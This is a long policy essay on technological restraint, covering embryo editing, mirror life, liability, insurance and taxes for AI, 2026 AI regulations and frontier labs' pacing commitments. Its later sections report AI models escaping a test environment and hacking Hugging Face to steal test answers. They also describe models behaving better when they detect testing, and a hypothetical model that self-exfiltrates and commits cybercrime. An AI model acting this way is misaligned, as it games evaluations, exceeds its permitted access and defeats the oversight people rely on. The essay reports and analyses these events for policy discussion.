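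About 70 countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos, according to Kauno diena's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, a Lithuanian news report. Commercial interest has still grown. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, said in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that a second company, Origin Genomics in New York, stores embryos donated by couples with serious inherited diseases in their families. Its scientists take stem cells from the embryos and test which editing tools might correct the genetic faults. Using an edited embryo to create a baby is illegal in the United States, but Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, wants to persuade people that the benefits outweigh the risks.

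Tie points out that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases. The market for editing embryos to prevent them is probably much smaller, since most couples at risk can already have their embryos tested and choose one without the disease. It would grow if parents also wanted to improve their children's health or looks. In 2025 two scientific societies and an industry group for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on such editing. Some of the industry group's companies had a commercial reason to agree, because a scandal over edited babies could damage their business of treating patients already born.

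The scientific objection is also changing. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University found that the standard editing method could cause embryos to lose whole chromosomes. In June 2026 the same group reported that a more precise method caused no chromosomal damage that it could detect. Egli and his colleagues still consider clinical use premature (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*). But if people hold back from using a technology mainly because it is unsafe, each improvement in safety weakens their reason to hold back. Those who also object to letting parents choose their children's traits will need to rely more on that argument.

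### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses almost only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. No one has made one, and most experts think it would take 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should try. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that few natural enemies could keep it in check, so it might cause fatal infections in many species and spread without limit.

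Several of these scientists had hoped to create mirror life. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group seeking to build mirror cells, and that Chinese and European funders supported related projects. Funders and scientists have since scaled back or abandoned these projects. Part of the push to examine the danger came from outside the field. According to Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began in 2019 to pay Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks that included mirror life. Grants like this reward researchers for finding dangers without requiring them to build anything.

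The warning had an unusually quick effect. Two of its signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, to the best of their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* recommended clear limits and a global forum to agree on them.

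*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. According to the policy, stopping privately funded research would require further legislation. That gap could matter, because private companies continued research on human embryos after Congress stopped federal funding for most of it in 1996. Several states later provided their own funding to keep stem-cell scientists from moving abroad.

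In late September, scientists and officials met in Singapore to discuss rules on mirror life. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written by hosts of the meeting, says there is still no binding global ban. Biologists disagree about where research should stop, because some steps towards a mirror organism are useful in themselves. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one mirror-image building block, and such drugs can last longer in the body because enzymes break them down less easily.

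Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, disputes the warning. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Ireland reports that computer simulations support the fear that most antibiotics would fail, but that it is less certain whether immune systems would. Researchers can test some of these predictions without making a mirror organism.

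Almost no one would gain much from being the first to build mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. A mirror bacterium would threaten its creators as much as their enemies. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that the United States should promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. That advice makes sense if being first brings no advantage. Kalra and colleagues also warn that some people might build mirror life anyway because they reject the evidence that it is dangerous, believe they can contain it or imagine that they could control it as a weapon.

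A commercial motive could still appear. John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could picture a drug company promising to build mirror life safely and asking the public to trust it. The restraint is two years old, and nobody has yet had both the ability and a strong reason to create a mirror bacterium.

### Was there any money in it?

A sceptic can explain most of these cases without assuming much self-control. Nuclear powers had a substitute for biological weapons, most prospective parents have a substitute for embryo editing, and mirror life has no customers. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four technologies that became a large industry, and scientists paused work on it for seven months. The ozone treaty, often cited as a triumph of cooperation, also became easier as manufacturers found substitutes. If people mainly give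 up what they don't want very much, these cases are weak evidence that they would give up a technology that earns hundreds of billions of dollars.

AI developers can charge their users, whereas nobody can charge for the cooler planet that geoengineering could produce. Korzekwa expected in 2023 that companies would find it easier to capture the value of AI than that of geoengineering or nuclear power. He also noted that many researchers had already built careers in AI, so a taboo on the subject would be much harder to establish than it was for climate scientists. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear reactor under construction, but they may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training a dangerous AI system or updating a search engine.

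The best reply is that low profits are sometimes a result of the prohibition. Technologies usually become cheaper as people build more of them. Sandberg gives the example of solar panels, whose price has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number sold has doubled. Suppose a banned technology would follow the same pattern, and its first units cost 100 each while customers would pay only 30. It would look like a commercial failure, and the ban would stop anyone from building enough units to find out otherwise. After six doublings, the cost would be 100 × 0.8⁶, or about 26, and the business would make money.

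In the United States and France, the cost of new nuclear reactors fell until about 1970, as the cost of a new technology usually does. It then rose, steeply in the United States and more gradually in France. Korzekwa attributes much of the American increase to regulation and public opposition, which raised the cost of each plant directly and also led engineers to build fewer plants and learn less. Opposition has similarly limited learning about geoengineering. Opponents cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, but their opposition is one reason nobody has collected that evidence.

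This reply shows that a market's present size is a poor measure of what people gave up. It is weaker for mirror life and biological weapons, which would have few buyers at any price. It also suggests that restraint is easiest before the profits arrive, because an industry that does not exist yet has no employees, shareholders or lobbyists to defend it. Once an industry exists, governments can still delay products with very large markets, as they do with drugs, but they do it by making companies prove that a drug is safe and effective, and most of those companies expect to sell it in the end.

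### What restraint costs

Giving up a technology can also kill people, and there is unusually good evidence of this from Germany's nuclear phase-out. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government immediately closed several reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, costing society roughly €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

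Safety could justify such a cost. Closing the reactors would be worthwhile if it lowered the annual chance of an accident causing €500 billion of damage by more than about 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Jarvis and his colleagues concluded that the actual risk was far too low to justify the closures. A higher estimate of the accident risk, or a higher value placed on avoiding nuclear waste, could change that conclusion.

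The people harmed by giving up a technology are also hard to identify. Nobody can say which deaths from lung or heart disease were due to the closure of a reactor, just as nobody can trace many of the harms that companies leave out of their calculations. A government that bans a technology may therefore ignore harm to strangers, much as a company that sells one may.

The more research a ban covers, the more benefits it is likely to give up. A ban on only the creation of mirror organisms would sacrifice very little, but it might leave a malicious group just one step from creating one. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes an argument for stopping research much earlier, even though this might rule out some beneficial science. The American policy of July 2026 also covers experiments that make existing germs more dangerous. In Infection Control Today's *Can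 We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said the policy could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. Unlike mirror bacteria, those germs already exist, and some of the research the policy stops might have helped doctors fight them.

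## Making dangerous work pay less

Few governments will ban a technology that already earns billions, but they can change what a company gains or loses by selling it. They can charge the company for harm, either before or after it happens, or keep a product off the market until it passes a test. Funders and journals have similar power over scientists. These measures don't depend on promises from rivals, but they do require an authority willing to enforce them.

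### Suing a company that cannot pay

If courts made a company pay for all the harm it caused, it would have as much reason to prevent accidents as its victims do. The company would look for the cheapest precautions itself, so officials would not need to know which ones work best.

This fails when the harm is larger than the company's worth. The firm worth 10 billion dollars would not spend 2 billion to remove a 1 per cent risk of causing 1,000 billion in damage. Doubling the damages would not change its decision, because it could not pay even the original sum. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

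One remedy is to punish near misses. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose the carelessness behind the 1 per cent risk also has a 20 per cent chance of causing a near miss. If a court could take everything the firm owned after a near miss, the firm's expected loss would rise to about 2 billion, enough to justify the precaution.

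American courts could not go nearly that far today. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the near miss caused $10 million of harm, the punitive award could hardly exceed $90 million, and a 20 per cent chance of paying that would add only $18 million to the firm's expected costs. Heavier penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. Some disasters may also come without warning.

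### Compulsory insurance

Insurance makes a firm pay for risk before an accident happens. If the firm had to carry 20 billion dollars of cover, an insurer that put the risk at 1 per cent would charge at least 200 million dollars, and the premium would fall if the firm became safer. But an insured firm loses less when something goes wrong, so it may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions outweigh this effect.

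Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, looks at how often insurers make the firms they cover safer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research. The best example of this is in nuclear power, where American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations regularly and sets premiums partly by what the inspectors find. Insurance against small, frequent pollution leaks has had little benefit and has sometimes made firms more careless, but insurance against rare and severe ones, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced them. Some cyber insurers have made matters worse by hiring lawyers who kept damaging findings about a client's security secret.

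Insurers also struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caught them unprepared, and affordable terrorism cover disappeared until the American government intervened. Trout finds that once insurers know a danger exists, they price it fairly well even with little data.

Trout would require only the few most advanced AI developers to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, including those involving biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude. Each developer would need at least about 2 billion dollars of cover and could not buy it from its own subsidiary. Trout expects commercial insurers to be unwilling to cover much more than 500 million dollars, so developers might form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk.

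The premiums alone would not deter much. Trout regards a price above 10 per cent of the cover as exorbitant, but even at that rate a developer would pay about 200 million dollars a year, which is little compared with what the leading companies spend on computing. Trout also estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about 20 billion dollars, a fiftieth of the damage in the example, and they could not cover human extinction at all. The insurer's power to refuse cover matters more, because an uninsured developer would have to stop. The insurer would resemble a licensing authority, except that it would lose money if it approved a company that then had an accident.

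Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have. Courts often judge that by what the rest of the industry does, so if every developer rushes, they may see rushing as normal. An insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer to keep standards low, since higher ones would expose its customers to more lawsuits. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

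Trout considers inability to pay claims a smaller problem for the industry than overconfident founders, the race for market share and the damage that one company's disaster would do to all the others. Google or Microsoft could survive a 20 billion dollar claim. OpenAI and Anthropic might not have survived one in 2025, but they have grown a great deal since. A mutual insurer would give competitors a shared stake in each other's safety. American nuclear operators built an effective system for policing one another, but only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

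### A tax that falls as fear fades

A government can also charge for a risk before anyone knows whether the harm will come. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove disastrous, and some sectors could not then switch back.

The longer nothing goes wrong, the safer the technology looks. In the paper's main example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The sectors where a disaster would do least damage should therefore switch to the new technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. If the new technology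 improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a delay of a few years at the start loses a smaller share of it.

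Companies switch too early because they count only part of the damage. The tax that would correct this for a given sector is

*τ* = *μλη* × (*δ* − *γ*) × *Q* / (*ρ* − *g*)

Here *μ* is the current chance that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The damage to society is *δQ*, where *Q* is the sector's output, and the company counts damage of *γQ*. The discount rate is *ρ* and the technology's growth rate is *g*.

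If the yearly damage in a sector would be four times output and the company counts half of it, the example's other values (*λ* = 0.05, *η* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.04 and *g* = 0.026) give a starting tax of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.014, or about 71 per cent of output. After 20 quiet years the tax falls to about 30 per cent. But if the technology grows at 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6, the starting tax is five times output, which amounts to a ban. Nobody can forecast growth that precisely decades ahead, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the values are.

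The tax also has to differ between sectors. A single rate can delay adoption but cannot change which companies adopt first, and the most eager may be the ones that would harm others most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Where officials cannot set separate taxes, they could let the less dangerous sectors decide freely whether to adopt the technology and bar the others from using it until a fixed date.

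*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists more practical obstacles. AI is hard to define and even harder to link to a particular harm, companies may move abroad, and some may treat the tax as a fee for carrying on as before. But tax authorities already know how to audit companies, and the revenue could pay for safety inspectors.

### When people learn by using it

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence about the danger arrives with time, regardless of how many people use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that many harms are discovered only through use. In that case, society learns nothing about those harms by waiting, and it may be better to adopt the technology quickly and stop if something goes wrong.

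Suppose one period of full use brings a benefit of 1, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the technology is harmful and also does damage of 3. On average, full use brings 1 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.2, so a society that could learn nothing from using the technology should not use it. But full use also reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is a 60 per cent chance that it is safe and that society can collect another 1 in the next period. If that later benefit counts for 0.9 today, it adds 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. The total is then 0.34, so society should try the technology even though it expects a loss in the first period.

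But if nobody can stop using the technology once they have started, the second period brings another expected loss, the total is −0.38, and society should not adopt it. If the chance of harm were 30 per cent instead, society should adopt fully when it can reverse the decision, but start at only about 59 per cent of full scale when it cannot.

The right model depends on the harm. A chatbot's bad legal advice shows up quickly in use, and the company can correct it. If an AI model can help someone start an epidemic, use would reveal the danger only once the epidemic had started. Gans writes mainly about familiar harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which he argues resemble those of earlier information technology. He accepts that delay makes more sense when researchers can discover the danger in a laboratory.

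*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or how far its interests differ from society's. The policy with the best guaranteed result is to cap how fast the company may scale up the technology and raise the cap as good news arrives. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and chooses its own pace. If it chooses to go slower, it has probably seen something worrying or wants to wait for more evidence. Since it cares less about the harm than society does, its caution is good for society too.

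The model includes only one company. With a rival close behind, a company might keep going at the maximum speed even after bad news, and the regulator would lose the benefit of what the company privately knows. The cap would still limit how fast both companies could go.

### Steering research before its harms are known

Regulators could also try to influence which technologies scientists work on. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) considers two competing designs, either of which might prove harmful. People discover any harm only by using them.

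Suppose each advance in a design adds 10 to its value, while the harm, if there is any, subtracts 15. A harmful design then has a net value of -5 after one advance and 5 after two. So if the leading design turns out to be harmful, moving every scientist to the alternative may be a mistake, because more work on the harmful design could make its benefits outweigh its harm, and the alternative might be harmful too.

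Gans compares four policies once officials know that one design is harmful. A ban on further research does worst, because people keep using the existing version and nobody improves it. A ban on use does better. A tax equal to the known harm does at least as well as a ban on use, and liability does at least as well as the tax. Liability can do better because the tax covers only harm that officials have already established. Someone who adopts an untested alternative pays no tax on it but could still be sued later, so they have a reason to consider its dangers now.

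This ranking offers no reassurance about catastrophes, because Gans assumes that the harm is at most twice the value of one advance. He says that much greater harm strengthens the case for a ban. He also limits damages to what the technology earns, which makes little difference when the harm is 15 and the earnings are 10 or 20, but much more when the harm is a hundred times what the firm is worth.

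### How drug companies came to test for years

Drug companies compete but still spend years testing their products, because they cannot legally sell a new drug otherwise. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine that its manufacturer had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that drugs worked.

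Since every company has to pass the same test, none can get ahead by skipping it. In the example where two firms both rush and each expects 40, a rule against rushing would give each 50. Drug companies still race each other to complete the trials. Patents then give the winner time to earn back the cost, and since 1984 American law has restored up to five years of patent life lost to testing and review. Approval also helps sales, because few doctors would prescribe an untested drug and few insurers would pay for it.

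Drugs are also well suited to testing. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated purpose, and researchers can give it to half the patients in a trial and compare them with the rest. Most of the danger falls on the people who take it, so a trial can limit the risk to a few thousand volunteers before millions of customers take the drug.

AI has few of these advantages. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and its developer may change it every few months. A drug works the same way in a trial as at home, but an AI model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Approval before sale would also come too late for some of the worst risks. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes, and thieves could steal a model before any customer has used it. A foreign drug company that skips the trials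 cannot sell in American pharmacies, but anyone can download a foreign open-weight model.

Even drug trials can miss rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence. A similar trial of a model could not show whether it will cause a catastrophe once in a million uses. The developer has to test for the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, but a model may have an ability that it doesn't show in a test.

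Testing also has drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Long trials also push companies towards drugs they can test quickly, as the research on cancer treatments found. A similar rule for AI might favour models that do well on standard tests over models that are safer in ways that are hard to measure.

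### The rules for AI in late 2026

The United States has moved towards government approval of AI models before release without passing a licensing law. In June 2026 an executive order invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch. The order described the scheme as voluntary and said it created no licence. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that this was licensing in practice.

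The AI framework lacks much of what makes drug approval work. A drug company knows roughly what evidence it must produce, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. If developers don't know the standard, they can't design their models to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are protecting the public or favouring a company. Thirty days is also very short for finding rare dangers, though it may be enough to notice obvious ones.

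Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

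California's law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, about an hour's revenue for a company with annual sales of $10 billion. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Its requirements are due to begin on 1 January 2027 and include reporting incidents within 72 hours.

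These three laws make it riskier for a developer to ignore a known danger, because regulators, journalists and lawyers can use its published plan and incident record against it if it breaks its promises. None of the laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and a company can avoid breaking its plan by promising very little.

### Rewarding scientists for caution

Funders have the most influence before a project begins, when scientists can still choose another topic. Scientists who already have a result stand to lose credit for it, perhaps to a close rival. Under rules from 2017, American health officials reviewed some experiments likely to create more dangerous viruses before funding them. Only a handful of projects reached the reviewers, partly because the funding agency decided which ones to send.

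The current American approach is much stricter. Under an executive order issued in May 2025, institutions that break its rules on dangerous biological research could lose eligibility for federal life-science grants for up to five years. That gives a university a strong reason to supervise its laboratories, since one group's violation could cost hundreds of others their funding. It may also lead universities to discourage useful research that comes close to what the rules restrict. The federal policy of July 2026 goes further and bars federal funding for some kinds of work altogether, though it mostly does not restrict privately funded laboratories.

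Journals can reduce how much credit a team loses by waiting. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers submitted up to six months after a rival team published the same finding. In the earlier example, a team that took six months for a safety review lost about 8 per cent of its expected credit. If policies like this one cut the penalty for coming second from 30 to 10 per cent, that loss would fall to 2.6 per cent. The public would lose very little from the change, because a second team's result is a useful check on the first.

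Scientists who never publish are harder to reward. Since the eighteenth century, the French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed descriptions of discoveries so that scientists can later prove when they made them. A modern version could let a few cleared reviewers read a dangerous result and confirm its quality to an employer or funder. The scientist would still get no citations, and the sealed file might attract spies. This would work best for results that become safe to publish within a few years, as the wartime papers on fission did.

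Funders can also pay people to look for dangers, as they did with mirror life. Asking authors to write about risks is a weaker measure. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required each paper to include a statement on its possible effects. Scientists could write one without changing their projects, and the prestige still came from the technical result. The conference replaced the statement with a checklist the following year.

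### Nielsen's safety loop

Michael Nielsen asks how a free society could routinely favour safer technology without a new campaign for each danger. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), he describes the problem as aligning a society's values and institutions, above all the market, with technologies that reduce risk.

Markets are already good at making dangerous work pay less in some industries. After the early crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes, because passengers avoid airlines whose planes crash. Nielsen calls this feedback a safety loop. It works when the harm is quick and obvious and falls on the customer. It worked only partly for refrigerators. Manufacturers replaced poisonous ammonia with chlorofluorocarbons, which made kitchens safer but damaged the ozone layer,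 where customers couldn't see the harm.

For harms of the second kind, Nielsen thinks societies have to build the loop themselves. A tax on dangerous technology could pay for a fund that invests in protective technology, much as some people want carbon taxes to pay for removing carbon from the air. He also suggests a website that would relentlessly document AI safety failures, and contracts that make it easier to fund public goods. In one such contract, an organiser promises to refund people's pledges and pay them a bonus if the total falls short of the target, so people have less reason to wait for others to pay.

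Nielsen's most serious doubt is whether anyone can tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, partly because it could help people manage the risks of nanotechnology. A fund following that advice would have paid for what many people now consider the greater danger. Nielsen wants independent and repeated assessments, which would help, but the fund would still have to choose its investments years before their effects were clear. Vaccines and fire-resistant building materials would be safer choices because people already understand their effects well.

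### Permissionless innovation

Some critics would drop most of these measures. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, summarise the view of Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who defends "permissionless innovation". Under his approach, developers would be free to try things, while governments would enforce existing laws against harms such as fraud and negligence, and encourage voluntary standards.

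Considerable history supports this view. American governments of the 1990s let companies build internet services without prior approval, and engineers solved many of the resulting problems faster than legislators could have. Spam filters have probably done more against junk email than any law. As Gans also argues, people who build and use a technology learn things that a regulator cannot know in advance. An approval system would prevent some of that learning, and nobody would notice the inventions lost as a result.

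The argument for permissionless innovation is strongest when mistakes are small enough to correct. A bad spam filter lets through some junk, and its maker improves it the next day. If a mistake could kill millions of people, there may be no chance to correct it, and existing law offers little protection because no company could pay for the harm. A person could, without contradiction, support permissionless innovation for almost all software and strict controls on the few models that might help cause a catastrophe.

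Rules can also protect the large companies they are supposed to restrain, by burdening smaller competitors more. If compliance costs 5 million dollars a year, that is 5 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of 100 million, but only 0.05 per cent for one with sales of 10 billion. Europe's privacy law offers some evidence of this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google's share of the remaining business grew.

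A rule that kept some newcomers out of an AI race might make it safer, because in several models of such races the danger grows with the number of competitors. But less competition usually means higher prices and fewer choices for consumers. Established companies that helped write the rule would also have reason to choose requirements that hurt their rivals, whether or not these reduced the risk. California limits this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That exempts most start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model.

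## Agreements among rivals to slow down

A company can slow down without a law. In its first safety policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. The company's new commitments depend partly on what its competitors do.

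### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model that significantly raises the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

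This reasoning works better for one company than for several. Suppose a careless rival's model creates a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.5 with weaker ones. Weakening the safeguards would add only 0.4 points, which OpenAI might not consider meaningful. But if five careful companies all made the same calculation, together they would add 2 points. Each would still have to be more careful than the rival, but the rival's standard would determine how far they could all weaken their safeguards.

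Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the company's change of policy to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

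Anthropic now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also makes three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
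- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it need not delay.

None of these promises covers the case where a careless rival is close behind, when the pressure to rush is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, but it does not commit to one. Its policy resembles that of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is only as careful as its lead allows.

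Conditional promises may still be useful. If every leading company promised to be as careful as the others, and each could check that the others were keeping their word, no company would have to risk going first. But one careless company would release all the others from the promise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals are being careful.

### The cost of acting alone

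Gan's simulation of three racing laboratories supports part of Anthropic's argument. He compares what happens when one laboratory cuts its capability research with what happens when all three make the same cut. The last column of the table follows from his formulas.

| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one laboratory cuts | Chance of catastrophe if all three cut | The lone laboratory's chance of winning the prize |
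|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no cut) | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

In each case, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves a little less than a third of the reduction in risk that all three would achieve together. A laboratory that cuts its research to 10 per cent of its computing power lowers the risk for everyone by 7 percentage points, but it gives up more than two-fifths of its own chance of winning. A company that thinks it would use the prize more responsibly than its rivals has a further reason not to slow down.

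Gan argues that a voluntary pledge by all three would not last either, because each could gain by speeding up while the others kept to it.

### From a petition to an accord

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test.

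On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Early figures in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* suggest that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement, but this did not oblige them to change anything.

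In a letter in early September, state lawmakers behind three American AI safety laws asked the companies to go further and immediately establish a mutually agreed framework for pacing, though the lawmakers had no power to require it (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face breach might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. With today's models, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

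1. Leading companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the companies keep their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

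Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not limit its speed. The Associated Press reported that leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now includes xAI, had also publicly supported slowing down. Their public support put pressure on them to act but did not commit them to a particular pace.

On 21 September, 22 political leaders called for compulsory testing and asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and help verify compliance. The call did not itself create the institution or require testing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the 22.

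Eight days later, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists of four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they hack into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
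3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

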